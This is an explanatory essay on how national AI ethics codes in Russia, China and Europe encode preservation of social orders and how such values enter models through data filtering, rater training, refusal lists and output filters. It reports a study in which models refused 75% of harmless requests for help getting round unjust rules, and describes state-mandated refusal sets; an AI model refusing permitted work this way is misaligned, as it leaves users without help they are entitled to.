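# How national AI ethics codes encode preservation of existing social orders

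## What AI ethics codes are and how they reach a model

An AI ethics code is a published statement of principles for people who build or use artificial intelligence. It is usually voluntary and usually issued or backed by a state. Russia has had one since October 2021. Its current English text, the *AI Ethics Code*, asks developers to regard "the preservation of traditions and the foundations of nations" as a core value, along with human creative potential, cultural and linguistic diversity, and moral, spiritual and cultural values. An earlier translation, the *Code of Ethics* (2021), has developers "take into account key values" instead, so little can be inferred from the English verb.

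Constitutions and school curricula contain many sentences like the Russian one, but this one matters more because AI systems now answer questions for a very large public. Chatbots give private advice on marriage, religion, history and politics, and their developers' decisions about tradition are present in each of those conversations. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users. Over half of its active users write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The training decisions of a few developers, built into a few models, therefore reach people whose societies disagree about what a tradition is worth and who may change it.

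Vladimir Putin told the AI Journey conference on 26 November 2026 that a model trained on foreign values quietly suggests them to millions of users and shapes their "value code" (Telyashev, 2026, *Путин предупредил об угрозе навязывания чужих ценностей через нейросети*). Six days later a Kremlin official, Boris Rapoport, said that the state needed to build its preferred ideology into AI quickly. He also said that more than half of the Russians who use AI rely on foreign models, as Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026) reports. A model could plausibly pass values on to its users, but neither man's remarks are evidence of how strong the effect is.

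A country's social order is its institutions, customs and distribution of authority at a given time. A preservation clause is a provision that says AI should protect some part of that order, whether a tradition, a national foundation, an ideology or social stability. A rights-centred code starts from individual rights, which limit its other aims. These labels describe single provisions better than whole countries. The Russian code, for example, has a preservation clause a few lines below a sentence that makes human rights and freedoms "the greatest value", and its next section tells developers to preserve people's autonomy and free will.

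### Five kinds of document

Ethics codes are easy to confuse with national strategies, laws, technical standards and the rules a company writes for its own model, but these texts differ a good deal in how binding they are.

An ethics code has the least legal force. The Russian code's official website, *AI Ethics Code*, describes the code as nonbinding, voluntary and limited to civil uses, and lists 1,294 signatories. The code covers only ethical matters that legislation does not yet regulate, and it requires signatories to obey national law, so the law takes precedence wherever one exists. But those who grant support to AI companies may take a company's membership into account, which gives developers a reason to sign that is largely unrelated to ethics.

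A national strategy is a government plan that sets goals, assigns work to ministries and directs money. It reaches developers mainly through budgets, but it can also influence a code. According to HSE University, whose experts helped draft the Russian code, that code takes account of the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence to 2030, which the president approved. An industry alliance developed the code with the government's Analytical Center and the Ministry of Economic Development. Companies join such a code voluntarily, even when the state helped write it.

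Binding law creates duties that a regulator or a court can enforce. China's 2023 measures on generative AI, for example, require generated content to align with core socialist values, the Communist Party's official list, and prohibit content that threatens national unity or social stability (Ball and Hackemann, *Position*, 2026). Russia's parliament passed its own AI law in July 2026, completing all three readings in two days. The law takes effect on 1 September 2026, with some provisions following in March 2027, according to CNews' *Как в России будут регулировать искусственный интеллект для поддержки духовно-нравственных ценностей* (2026). It creates two statuses, sovereign model and national model, for systems meant to promote spiritual and moral values. But a binding law need not impose duties on every developer. In Russia, the check on a model's values would be voluntary, and passing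 it would open the way to state support and public procurement, according to BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность*.

A technical standard turns a requirement into something people can measure, for example with a set of test questions, a procedure and a pass mark. It is binding only when a law, a contract or a public tender refers to it. The testing rules that Russia's digital ministry published in November 2026 are a draft government decree rather than a technical standard, but they would serve much the same purpose. TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) reports that an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences would compare a model's answers with reference data to check whether they comply with the law and traditional values.

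Finally, companies write their own rules. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" for its model Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes this document from terms of service and from a list of banned outputs. No legislature passed it, but a document of this kind influences a model most directly, because the company that writes the rules also trains the model. A state that wants the same influence has to work through a company or build its own model.

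### From text to behaviour

A published code changes how a model behaves only if somebody at a company does the technical work of applying it. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that Chinese models still tended towards American values on two widely used surveys, despite the official directive.

Suppose a 24-year-old asks a chatbot whether to move out of the family home before marrying, against their parents' wishes. The model behind the chatbot consists largely of weights, usually billions of numbers that training adjusts. It uses them to calculate how probable each possible next fragment of text is, picks one, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The alignment target is the set of values, instructions or rules that the developer trains the model to act on, which here might be respect for family custom or helping the user reach their own decision. Declining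 to discuss the question is called refusal, and talking about something else instead, such as rents, is called deflection.

The developer first decides what to include in the training data. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) explains that what is absent from the data is largely absent from the output. A model trained on hardly any accounts of people who left home unmarried and did well has little to offer the 24-year-old on that side of the question. Developers already filter training text to remove duplicates, personal details and adult sites. Lists of keywords and blocked domains are good at removing particular facts or events. Trained classifiers, programs that sort text by its content, can remove something more abstract, such as a viewpoint.

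States can influence training data by having material removed or added. Ball and Hackemann, citing press and research reports from 2024, write that Chinese companies filter out material that conflicts with core socialist values, and that the Party newspaper People's Daily has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training. Putin has asked public authorities and scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material for domestic models, according to Kommersant's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026).

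A speech law can also affect models whose developers never agreed to follow it. Russian law makes public opposition to the war in Ukraine a crime, with sentences of up to 15 years, so Russian-language web pages on the subject lean heavily towards the state's view. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) gives this reason for filtering Russian text with special care when building the language model TildeOpen. The reasoning is sound, since text is a poor guide to what people think when the law suppresses one side. But the filter is also a choice of values, and a Russian official could describe it in much the same words that Western critics use for Chinese filtering. Not all developers correct for the problem. Ball and Hackemann cite several studies in which Western models withheld information when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, and they attribute this to the text available in that language.

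The developer next trains the model on examples and ratings. In the most common method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer adjusts the main model's weights so that its answers score well. The result depends heavily on who the raters are and what the company tells them. If the company asks them to favour answers that remind the 24-year-old of the parents' wishes, the model learns to give such answers. Different instructions can produce a model that helps to draw up a budget for a flat instead.

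Written principles can replace some of the raters' work. Abiri describes how Anthropic trained earlier models on a shorter set of principles, using automated feedback that rewarded answers that followed the text and penalised those that didn't. A state's ethics code could enter training this way almost word for word. The text would also be easy to revise, because the developer could edit a sentence without collecting thousands of new ratings.

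Developers use the same training to teach refusal rules. They decide which requests the model must decline and train it on examples of declining them. Ball and Hackemann note that China's internet regulator reportedly requires providers to keep 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A broad rule against undermining the family could lead a model to refuse the question about moving out.

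Refusals can protect an existing order even where no state has asked for it. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested seven families of models on requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models declined in 75% of responses, even when the request carried no risk of dangerous use and the model discussed what was wrong with the rule. The scenarios were synthetic, so the rate among real users may well differ, but the result is evidence against the view that only authoritarian codes produce deferential models.

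The last stage is the serving layer, which is whatever a provider adds when it runs the finished model. It includes the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that precedes the user's message, and filters that check the message or the model's answer. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) reports that a filter in Microsoft's Azure cloud service blocked a test question about how to hunt down a human before it reached OpenAI's model o4-mini. The researchers counted this as a refusal, although the model had generated nothing. Filters can also act after the model answers. Financial Times journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping before a refusal replaced it.

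Ball and Hackemann rate each stage by what it demands of the developer and how deep a change it makes. They put refusal training in the middle row.

| Stage | Computing power needed | Ease of change | Depth of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Very high | Moderate to difficult | Fundamental |
| Training on examples, ratings or written rules | Moderate to high | Moderate | Persistent |
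| System prompts and filters in the serving layer | Negligible to moderate | Easy | Superficial |

These ratings are the two researchers' judgement rather than measurements, but they have a practical use. A missing answer in a company's app does not show where the restriction is. A restriction in a filter disappears when somebody else runs the same weights without that filter. A refusal that the developer trained into the weights remains in every copy of them, although further training can remove it. A gap in the original data is harder to repair because somebody has to supply the missing material.

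At every stage, an employee also has to turn a phrase such as "preservation of traditions" into a word list, a briefing for raters or a set of forbidden prompts. The Russian code does not specify how to do this, so two companies could sign it in good faith and build models that give the 24-year-old opposite advice.

### What a code preserves, and for whom

Ball and Hackemann's central point is that alignment techniques fit any purpose. The methods that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. So the first question is what values a developer should train a model on, and whether a state's code is a good source for them. Ball and Hackemann call it misuse when alignment violates internationally recognised human rights, or when it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or contest the decision.

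If a code's preservation clause shapes widely used models, it might also contribute to value lock-in, where one set of values becomes very hard to revise for a long time.

The third question is what the same model should do when it operates under many governments whose laws conflict. Building a separate version for each country costs money, and Ball and Hackemann warn that a provider may instead apply the strictest country's rules to everyone.

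Every code preserves something, so it is more useful to ask what a code preserves, for whom, and how people can change it than to object that it preserves anything. A rights-centred code preserves a legal settlement that lets individuals hold out against the majority and the state. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. This refusal also protects a distribution of authority, though one that many readers will approve of.

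The *AI Ethics Code* partly answers the first two parts by naming the traditions and foundations of nations, peoples, ethnic groups and social groups. It covers change in less detail. Sectoral documents may expand its provisions or make them more specific, and a commission with members from business, science and government may oversee its application, but the text contains no procedure for deciding which traditions count or when one has lapsed. The draft testing rules are more specific about timing and would let the test tasks change at most once a year, according to TV Rain.

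## How to read a code for what it preserves: Russia and China

A sentence about tradition can let people live by a custom in one code, and in another give officials grounds to stop people from abandoning that custom. Six questions help to distinguish these uses in any state's code.

### The six questions

1. What does the clause protect? It may be a person, a group, a nation, a state or a tradition. A right to speak a minority language belongs to the speakers, who may also give the language up. A government can use protection for the language itself against speakers who want to drop it.
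2. Who may invoke it? If only a ministry can, the clause works as a power of the ministry. If nobody can, it is closer to a statement of attitude.
3. Does it limit rights or stand beside them? Small connecting words usually decide this. "Subject to" and "without prejudice to" put one provision above another, and a plain list doesn't.
4. Who interprets it? Somebody has to decide what counts as a tradition or as the public interest, so it matters who appoints that person or body.
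5. What happens in a conflict? A code may rank its values, set out a test for weighing them or name somebody to decide. Otherwise the developer decides, perhaps with one eye on whoever awards contracts.
6. Does the code provide for its own revision? A revision clause is worth more if it specifies who can start the process and on what grounds.

The provision that settles a conflict may be several pages away from the one that mentions tradition, so it helps to read the whole document before answering.

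### Russia's code, clause by clause

Section 1.1 of the *AI Ethics Code* contains both the sentence that ranks human rights highest and the line on traditions. Its chapter heading is about protecting human beings at large and "every person in particular", but the section also protects groups, because the traditions in its list belong to nations, peoples and groups. The list doesn't include the state, and it doesn't favour the majority, at least on paper. Its wording covers Tatar and Buryat customs as much as Russian Orthodox ones.

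The two English versions differ on the verb. The Russian text uses *uchityvat'*, "to take into account", so the milder 2021 translation is closer. In Russian, one sentence contains both duties: technologies should help people to realise their abilities, or at least not hinder them, and should take the listed values into account. *Ustoi*, translated as "foundations", usually means settled moral and social ways rather than constitutional structures.

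Nothing in section 1.1 allows tradition to restrict a right. The section lists traditions alongside rights but ranks them somewhat lower, because it calls rights the "greatest value". The duty to obey national law is a stronger limit, and it is the provision most likely to shrink rights. Section 1.3 extends this duty to every area and stage of a developer's work. If a law restricts speech, the code's high ranking of human rights gives the developer no ground for refusing to follow that law.

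Section 1.4 has a smaller gap. It tells companies to check that their algorithms and data don't discriminate intentionally by race, gender, political views or religion, among other grounds. But different rules for different groups of users don't count as discrimination if the company declares them openly. A chatbot that gave Muslim and Orthodox users different advice on marriage would apparently pass if its maker had announced the practice.

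Under Section 2.1, decisions about AI that significantly affect society and the state should come with a scientific forecast of their social and economic consequences and a study of possible changes in society's "value and cultural development". This duty to forecast doesn't require anyone to prevent the changes, and a government that wanted to speed up a shift in attitudes could commission the same study. The Russian text and the 2021 English text, the AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*, add that the study should take national priorities into account. The current English edition omits this phrase.

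Under Section 2.3, developers should go beyond forecasting and prohibit or limit "morally unacceptable consequences" for individuals and society. They should judge what is unacceptable by the code's own provisions, including the list in 1.1. A developer could therefore start from a forecast that young people will marry later, appeal to the value of tradition, and conclude that they have a duty to prevent this. The code neither requires nor excludes this reasoning, and another developer could use the section on autonomy to reach the opposite conclusion.

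State power is most explicit in section 2.9, which places the use of "general" AI under state control. The section's title refers to recursive self-improvement (AI that improves its own design), and its first sentence encourages developers to cooperate against threats from general systems. This is a safety provision, and people with no interest in Russian traditions might well support it. But it also gives the state authority without naming the body that holds it or limiting its use. Today's chatbots handle a far wider range of tasks than the systems of 2021 did, and the code has no definition that would settle whether they count as general.

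Nobody can go to court over a breach of the code alone. A company that volunteers to join agrees to follow recommendations and should appoint an ethics officer within two months. Members of the public can write to the code's commission about an unethical use of AI and, according to the *AI Ethics Code* website, will receive a reply. Section 2.8 lets companies set up voluntary certification and labels for systems that comply with the law and the code. Such a label could give companies a commercial reason to follow the line on traditions, which the text alone does not.

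The commission also does most of the interpreting. Signatories and their ethics officers created it on 30 May 2022 (AI Alliance, *A Commission on AI Ethics has been established in Russia*, 2022), and signatories' representatives voted on its chairman and members again in July 2024 (AI Alliance, *The new composition of the Commission*, 2024). The chairman, Andrey Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Other members include managers from Yandex, MTS and other companies, as well as academics, lawyers and an official of the government's Analytical Center. The commission has announced recommendations on subjects including self-driving cars, the transparency of algorithms and digital simulations, which are ordinary topics in technology ethics anywhere.

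A newer body, the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Advisory Council*, could change how the code is interpreted. Seven of its 30 listed members come from religious organisations, including five from the Russian Orthodox Church. Its stated purpose is to ensure harmony between progress and "the spiritual foundations of society". The council only advises, and most of its other members also sit on the commission, but clergy would now have a formal role in settling any dispute over tradition.

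To help developers resolve conflicts, the code puts national law first and ranks human rights highest among the values. Neither rule helps much with the case of the 24-year-old who wants to leave the family home before marrying. Autonomy favours the move, family custom opposes it, and the code has no test for weighing a tradition against a private choice. Treating human rights as the "greatest value" ought to favour the user, but a developer who sides with the parents can correctly point out that the code also calls for traditions to be taken into account.

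The code has no revision clause, yet its sponsors have changed the English text. The 2021 version required compliance with the law of the Russian Federation, referred to the country's National Security Strategy and called for a "national school" of AI development. The current edition refers to national legislation in general, omits the strategy and calls for an international school, but it keeps the line on traditions. These changes suit a document that now seeks foreign signatories.

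### Who wrote the Russian code, and why

One view is that codes like this express the state's ideology. *Russia China Alliance Would Build Artificial Intelligence for Dictators* (2024), an opinion article in The Moscow Times, describes a scenario in which Russia persuades China to share an AI ethics framework that "safeguards authoritarians".

The Russian state took part in creating the code. According to HSE University, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said at the code's presentation that in December 2020 Putin had given the AI community the task of writing one. The Presidential Administration supported the drafting, and its first deputy chief of staff, Sergey Kiriyenko, attended the signing on 26 October 2021, according to the AI Alliance. The code's reference to the National Security Strategy also suggests state involvement, since the version Putin approved in July 2021 has a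 chapter on protecting traditional Russian spiritual and moral values.

Companies had at least as large a part in the work. According to TASS, all the members of the AI Alliance, the industry group behind the code, signed it: Yandex, MTS, VK, Sber, Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund. Neznamov, who now chairs the commission, led the alliance's working group on regulation. In remarks published by the alliance, he called the code an opportunity for the industry to create "soft law" to regulate itself. The alliance also reports that it discussed the text with more than 1,000 experts, though that number doesn't show whose comments changed the draft.

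The best evidence on motives comes from Papyshev and Yarime (2022), *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence*. They interviewed 50 policymakers, company representatives and academics in Russia and found that the country's large technology companies had strongly influenced AI policy. The companies had seen a chance to escape oversight by getting concrete regulatory measures removed, which left only ethical principles that nobody could enforce. Papyshev and Yarime call this a regulatory gift. The government gave it deliberately, because officials believed the public would gain more from local innovation than from consumer protection. Lighter rules also fitted a wider plan to shield the domestic IT sector from sanctions. The gift can harm the public by allowing ethics washing, in which a company uses ethical language to look responsible without changing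 what it does.

This finding counts against the view that the code is mainly an instrument of ideology. An ideological instrument would probably define the values it protects, give an official body final authority over them, and penalize those who ignore them. The Russian code does none of this. Its principles are vague, membership is voluntary, and the signatories elect the commission, which is what companies would want if they hoped to avoid binding rules.

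However, the finding explains the form of the code better than its wording, because a company that wants to avoid regulation has no particular need to mention traditions. The most likely explanation is that the sentence pleased the state and placed no burden on the companies, but this is an inference from their interests. State and industry also overlap. The state holds a majority of Sberbank, controls Gazprom Neft through Gazprom and owns the Russian Direct Investment Fund, so a company like Sberbank can resist consumer protection rules and still share its owner's view of the nation.

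Mikhailovsky and Seredkina (2025), in *Political Philosophy of Technology and Responsible Innovation in a Multipolar World*, describe the same drafting process more favourably. They object to a classification by Chinese scholars that treats Russian AI as centralised and lacking cooperation. They consider the code a counterexample because the central bank, HSE University, the Institute of Philosophy of the Russian Academy of Sciences, Sber, Yandex and experts in law and security all contributed to it. They add that ethics officers in each signatory organisation continue the discussion.

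A list of participants shows only who took part, though, while Papyshev and Yarime's interviews offer evidence about whose views prevailed. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina themselves cite research finding that Russian society takes practically no part in decisions about science and technology. They also find the code's passages on values largely declarative, and suggest adding the collective good, cultural identity and technological sovereignty. This is a problem for the ideological reading, since two philosophers who want a more distinctively Russian AI ethics think the code still contains little of it.

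The motives behind the code in 2021 do not determine how it is used later. In September of that year Irina Rukavishnikova, a senior member of the upper house of parliament, said that its principles should develop into legal norms (AI Alliance, *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Federation Council*, 2021). Neznamov and Chache, a Sberbank colleague, now describe Russia's approach as a mixture of statutory, ethical and technical regulation (*What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*). Since the 2026 law is on its way into force, the companies may only have delayed legal regulation.

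### China's Principles and Norms

China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued its Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI in 2019. An expert group drafted the eight principles, which the research institute MERICS called the most official statement of China's approach up to that point in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021). On 25 September 2021, a state committee of specialists published Ethical Norms that apply the Principles in more detail, with six basic norms and 18 specific ones. Two English translations are worth comparing: *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, and *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

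Most of the Norms' language about values is in the first paragraph of Article 3. In CSET's translation, AI activities should be people-centred, follow shared human values, respect human rights and "comply with national or regional ethics". The next sentence calls for prioritising the public interest and for harmony between humans and computers. It ends with a "community of common destiny for humanity", a phrase from Chinese foreign policy. The Norms do not mention tradition, socialism or the Communist Party. They protect humanity, the public and, in the articles on privacy and consent, the individual user.

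The preservation clause in the Chinese code is its short phrase about national or regional ethics. The phrase is less conspicuous than the Russian list of traditions, but it is stronger. "Comply with" is a stricter requirement than the Russian code's "take into account". The phrase also leaves those ethics undefined, so it protects whatever the authorities or prevailing opinion in a place treat as ethical. Article 20 also strictly bans using AI to endanger national security or public safety, or to harm public interests.

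Other articles of the Chinese code protect the individual in more detail than the Russian code does. They give people the right to refuse an AI service, to withdraw from an interaction at any time and to stop the system. Article 16 requires suppliers to offer a simple way to leave an AI mode, whereas the Russian code only encourages companies to let users end a conversation.

More surprisingly, Article 7 requires those who manage AI, including those who write laws or carry out inspections, to define the boundaries of their power. They must respect privacy, freedom and dignity, and may not use power improperly to infringe legal rights. The Russian code has no comparable article on official power. But Article 7 protects people only as far as the law does, because an official who restricts a freedom under a valid statute infringes no legal right.

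The Norms do not specify what the public interest has priority over. It could be company profit, which few people would object to, or the human rights mentioned in the preceding sentence of the Norms. This priority is the closest thing to a rule for conflicts, and its meaning depends on the committee that issued the Norms, which Article 23 makes their interpreter. MERICS counted seven committee members in 2021, including executives of the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii.

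The Norms contain no procedure for invoking them against anyone. CSET notes that the document neither specifies how it should be enforced nor mentions any punishment, though Article 21 encourages people to report safety flaws, gaps in the law and regulation that has fallen behind. Article 25 provides for revision "in due course", as the economy, society and AI develop. Russia's code has no such clause, but even under the Chinese code, nobody outside the committee has a way to start a revision.

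### What the Chinese words mean in official use

MERICS warns European readers not to take familiar terms at face value. It argues that the mention of human rights in the 2019 Principles does not imply support for liberal democratic values, and that "societal security" means stability, which the authorities maintain by placing collective wellbeing, as defined by the Communist Party, above individual freedoms. On this account, the leadership sees no contradiction between publishing AI ethics and using AI to monitor Uighurs in Xinjiang, because it regards the monitoring as protecting the majority from a threat.

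MERICS supports some parts of this reading better than others. Its account of rights fits the data protection rules of the time, which restricted what companies could collect but left the government almost free to gather data for public security. It is more tentative about harmony, suggesting that "human-machine harmony", read together with the government's 2017 AI plan, which calls for guiding public opinion, may indicate an intention to prepare society for more monitoring. By itself, the phrase describes people and machines getting along, and Zeng Yi, a scientist who helped draft several of the Chinese documents, uses it to mean a beneficial symbiosis between the two.

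Mikhailovsky and Seredkina argue that Western writing on responsible innovation treats open deliberation among autonomous individuals as a neutral procedure, although it belongs to one political tradition among several. They read Chinese AI ethics through the Confucian ideas of harmony (*he*) and virtue (*de*). On this view, the good is a proper order that virtuous government maintains, and citizens don't need to negotiate it. Historically, the literati, scholars who also served the state, connected rulers and people. Today's scientists and policy experts play a similar role through committees and white papers. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina call this moral mediation and say it replaces public participation.

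Their argument is a useful corrective for anyone who treats a missing consultation clause as proof of bad faith, but it has problems as a reading of the Norms. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina present "harmony and friendliness" as one of the Norms' main imperatives, although none of the six basic norms has that title and the phrase refers to humans and computers. They also write that China had built provisions of the Norms into its data security and personal information laws by 2021. China passed both laws before the Norms appeared.

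The appeal to culture also makes Chinese opinion look more uniform than it is. MERICS cites a 2019 survey in which over 70 percent of respondents were concerned about privacy violations from facial recognition. When the head of the search company Baidu said in 2018 that Chinese people cared less about privacy, users attacked the remark on social media, a sign that they had not agreed to let experts speak for them.

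The two accounts agree on the facts more than their tone suggests. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina call China a "technocratic Leviathan" in which companies act more as extensions of the state than as partners. Both accounts say Chinese AI ethics places collective order above the individual, but they differ over whether the people who define that order are entitled to do so. Confucian philosophy can explain why harmony is valuable without showing that the Communist Party is entitled to decide what counts as harmonious. The Norms provide no way for a citizen who thinks the Party is wrong to appeal.

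### The answers side by side

The table uses China's 2021 Norms, as the more detailed of its two documents.

| Question | Russia's AI Ethics Code | China's Ethical Norms |
|---|---|---|
| What is the protected object? | The person; also the values, traditions and foundations of nations, peoples and groups | Humanity, the public and individual users; also national or regional ethics and national security |
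| Who may invoke the clause? | Nobody in court; anyone may write to the commission | No enforcement procedure; people may report problems |
| Does it limit rights? | It stands beside rights and nominally below them; the duty to obey national law sets the firmer limit | It stands beside rights; the priority of the public interest may limit them |
| Who interprets? | A commission that signatories elect, with an advisory council that includes clergy | The state committee that issued the Norms |
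| What happens in a conflict? | National law comes first and rights are the "greatest value"; no test for weighing traditions | The public interest has priority; no statement of what it outweighs |
| Is there a revision clause? | No, although the English text has changed | Yes, "in due course", without a procedure |

Several of these answers depend on translation. CSET has "national or regional ethics" where AGORA has "national and regional ethical norms", which matters to a developer in a region whose customs differ from the capital's. AGORA's text of Article 10 calls on researchers to carry out "self-censorship", which suggests political silence in English. The surrounding sentence is about building ethics into research, so "self-review" would fit at least as well. AGORA's status label can also mislead, because it lists the Norms as proposed and not yet enacted, while Article 25 puts them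 into effect from the day of publication.

Quoting one clause alone can distort a code in either direction. A critic can cite the Russian code's line on traditions and leave out the sentence that ranks human rights highest. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina, who admire the code, also omit human rights from their summary of the values in section 1.1. They include the preservation of "national identity", although the code refers to cultural and linguistic "diversity and identity" without the word "national". Readers can just as easily credit an ethics code with the contents of another document. The Moscow Times uses the term "ethical framework" for Chinese technical standards under which developers sample their training text and reject unacceptable data. The Norms contain nothing so specific.

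The most common error is to assume that a code describes what happens in practice. Megvii has ethical principles and an AI ethics committee to oversee them, but one of the committee's listed international members says he never joined, according to MERICS, which could not tell whether the committee had changed anything. Yet official language about rights and privacy can matter even in an authoritarian state. In 2019 a visitor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for introducing facial recognition at its entrance, and won. Other lawsuits followed, and Chinese lawmakers tightened the rules on biometric data.

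## Codes centred on individual rights, and codes that combine rights with national values

Some rights-centred codes openly state the social order behind them. The European Commission's 2019 policy paper *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* calls for AI to integrate "the values on which our societies are based". Putin's complaint about foreign values rests on a similar premise, but he and the Commission disagree about which values a model should carry. The Commission lists human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights, including the rights of minorities. Several of these let people challenge or replace those who govern them. Others are fixed commitments, and the six questions help to separate the two.

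### The European Union's guidelines and its AI Act

An expert group advising the European Commission presented the EU's ethics code on 8 April 2019, after a public draft had drawn more than 500 comments. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists the code's seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, societal and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. The requirements mostly protect individuals, whom AI should help to make informed decisions. They also cover society, future generations and other living beings, but none concerns a tradition, a religion or a national foundation.

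The Guidelines are stricter than the Russian code about conflicts between rights and other aims. The Russian text calls human rights the "greatest value", which still allows a developer to weigh them against something else. In the Guidelines, some fundamental rights "cannot be subject to a balancing exercise", with human dignity as the example. The blog summary *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) points out that the experts did not list which other principles are absolute. The rule would prohibit a system that humiliates people for a public benefit. It would do little for the 24-year-old who wants to leave home before marrying, because neither the move nor the parents' objection obviously threatens anyone's dignity. The requirement about informed decisions is more useful there, since it favours a chatbot that sets out the options over one that pushes the user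 towards the parents' view.

Nobody can sue over a breach of the Guidelines, and developers interpret the text themselves. In July 2020 the expert group turned it into a self-assessment checklist, after a trial in which companies and other organisations outside the group commented on an earlier version. The experts also called the Guidelines a living document that they expected to change, which is a firmer commitment to revision than the Russian code contains.

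The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, and it changes who may invoke a clause. Its purpose article combines a market in trustworthy AI with the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law. In the 2024 text, which the EU amended in 2026, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act may complain to a national regulator, and people affected by certain automated decisions can ask for an explanation. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use many of the systems the Act classes as high-risk. The Court of Justice of the EU, which neither the developers nor the Commission controls, has the final say on how to interpret the Act.

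Some of the Act's categories show which institutions its drafters were worried about. The high-risk list includes AI that helps judges research and apply the law, and AI intended to influence elections or how people vote. The Act also bans social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse in unrelated settings. But it does not list opinions that a chatbot must express about marriage, religion or the nation, and it has no counterpart to China's core socialist values.

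The Act also has gaps. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so its protection is weakest where a state has most power over individuals. Most of its duties fall on the makers and users of particular kinds of system, so a general chatbot that steadily nudged people towards one view of family life might never fall into a high-risk category.

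### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and Russia has been outside it since 2022. The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The preamble states that the drafters wanted a legal framework that "effectively preserves shared values", which it identifies as human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

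Article 5 describes more clearly than any other passage in these texts the order that a rights-centred document protects. States must take measures against the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes, including the separation of powers, the independence of judges and access to justice. They must also seek to protect people's fair access to public debate and their "ability to freely form opinions". A government that trained a national chatbot to keep voters away from an opposition party's arguments would struggle to reconcile that with Article 5, even if no voter noticed.

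On the third question, whether the preserved values limit rights, the Convention treats the two as aligned. Article 4 requires AI activities to be consistent with the human rights obligations that each state already has under international and domestic law. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) confirms that no provision is meant to create new human rights. It also gives states a margin of flexibility because their "legal systems, traditions and practices" differ, and leaves them to balance competing interests in each sector. Tradition therefore has a role in this treaty too, as a reason for states to carry out the same duties in different ways.

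The Convention is less strict than its preamble suggests. It requires states to act against AI that would damage rights, but lets them vary their measures according to how severe and how likely the harm is. States must apply it to public authorities and to private firms acting for them. For other companies, states can either apply the Convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through the AI Act, so the Convention would reach European AI companies mainly through the Act.

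The Convention's largest exception is for national security. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence. In proposing that the EU join, the European Commission (2025) stressed that security activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. However, the government that runs a surveillance programme will usually be the first to judge whether the programme meets that condition.

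The Convention also has separate articles on remedies, public consultation, amendment, dispute settlement and withdrawal. It therefore deals with revision better than the Russian or Chinese code does, at least for states, but a citizen who wants a change has to persuade a government to propose one.

The treaty is not yet in force. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that Albania's signature on 15 June 2026 brought the total to 21. Signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. According to the Council of Europe, the treaty takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states.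 The EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

### UNESCO and cultural diversity

UNESCO's 193 member states, including Russia and China, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI on 23 November 2021. The Recommendation is not binding, and individuals cannot bring complaints under it, but it is the only one of these texts that nearly every government has accepted.

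The Recommendation's first value is respect for human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity. Its rule for handling conflicts between values is more developed than the Russian code's. Users of the text should assess each case individually, and any limit on a right must have a basis in law and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. The Recommendation also opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Each state interprets these words for itself, which helps explain how governments with very different practices could all vote for them.

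The Recommendation gives culture a much larger place than the European documents do. It encourages states to use AI to preserve and promote cultural heritage, including endangered and indigenous languages. On its own, this resembles the Russian line on traditions and cultural diversity, but another passage opposes using AI to narrow people's choice of lifestyles, beliefs and opinions. A developer could cite the passage on heritage to justify collecting recordings of a disappearing language, and the passage on choice to justify a chatbot that answers young speakers of that language in the majority language when they ask for it.

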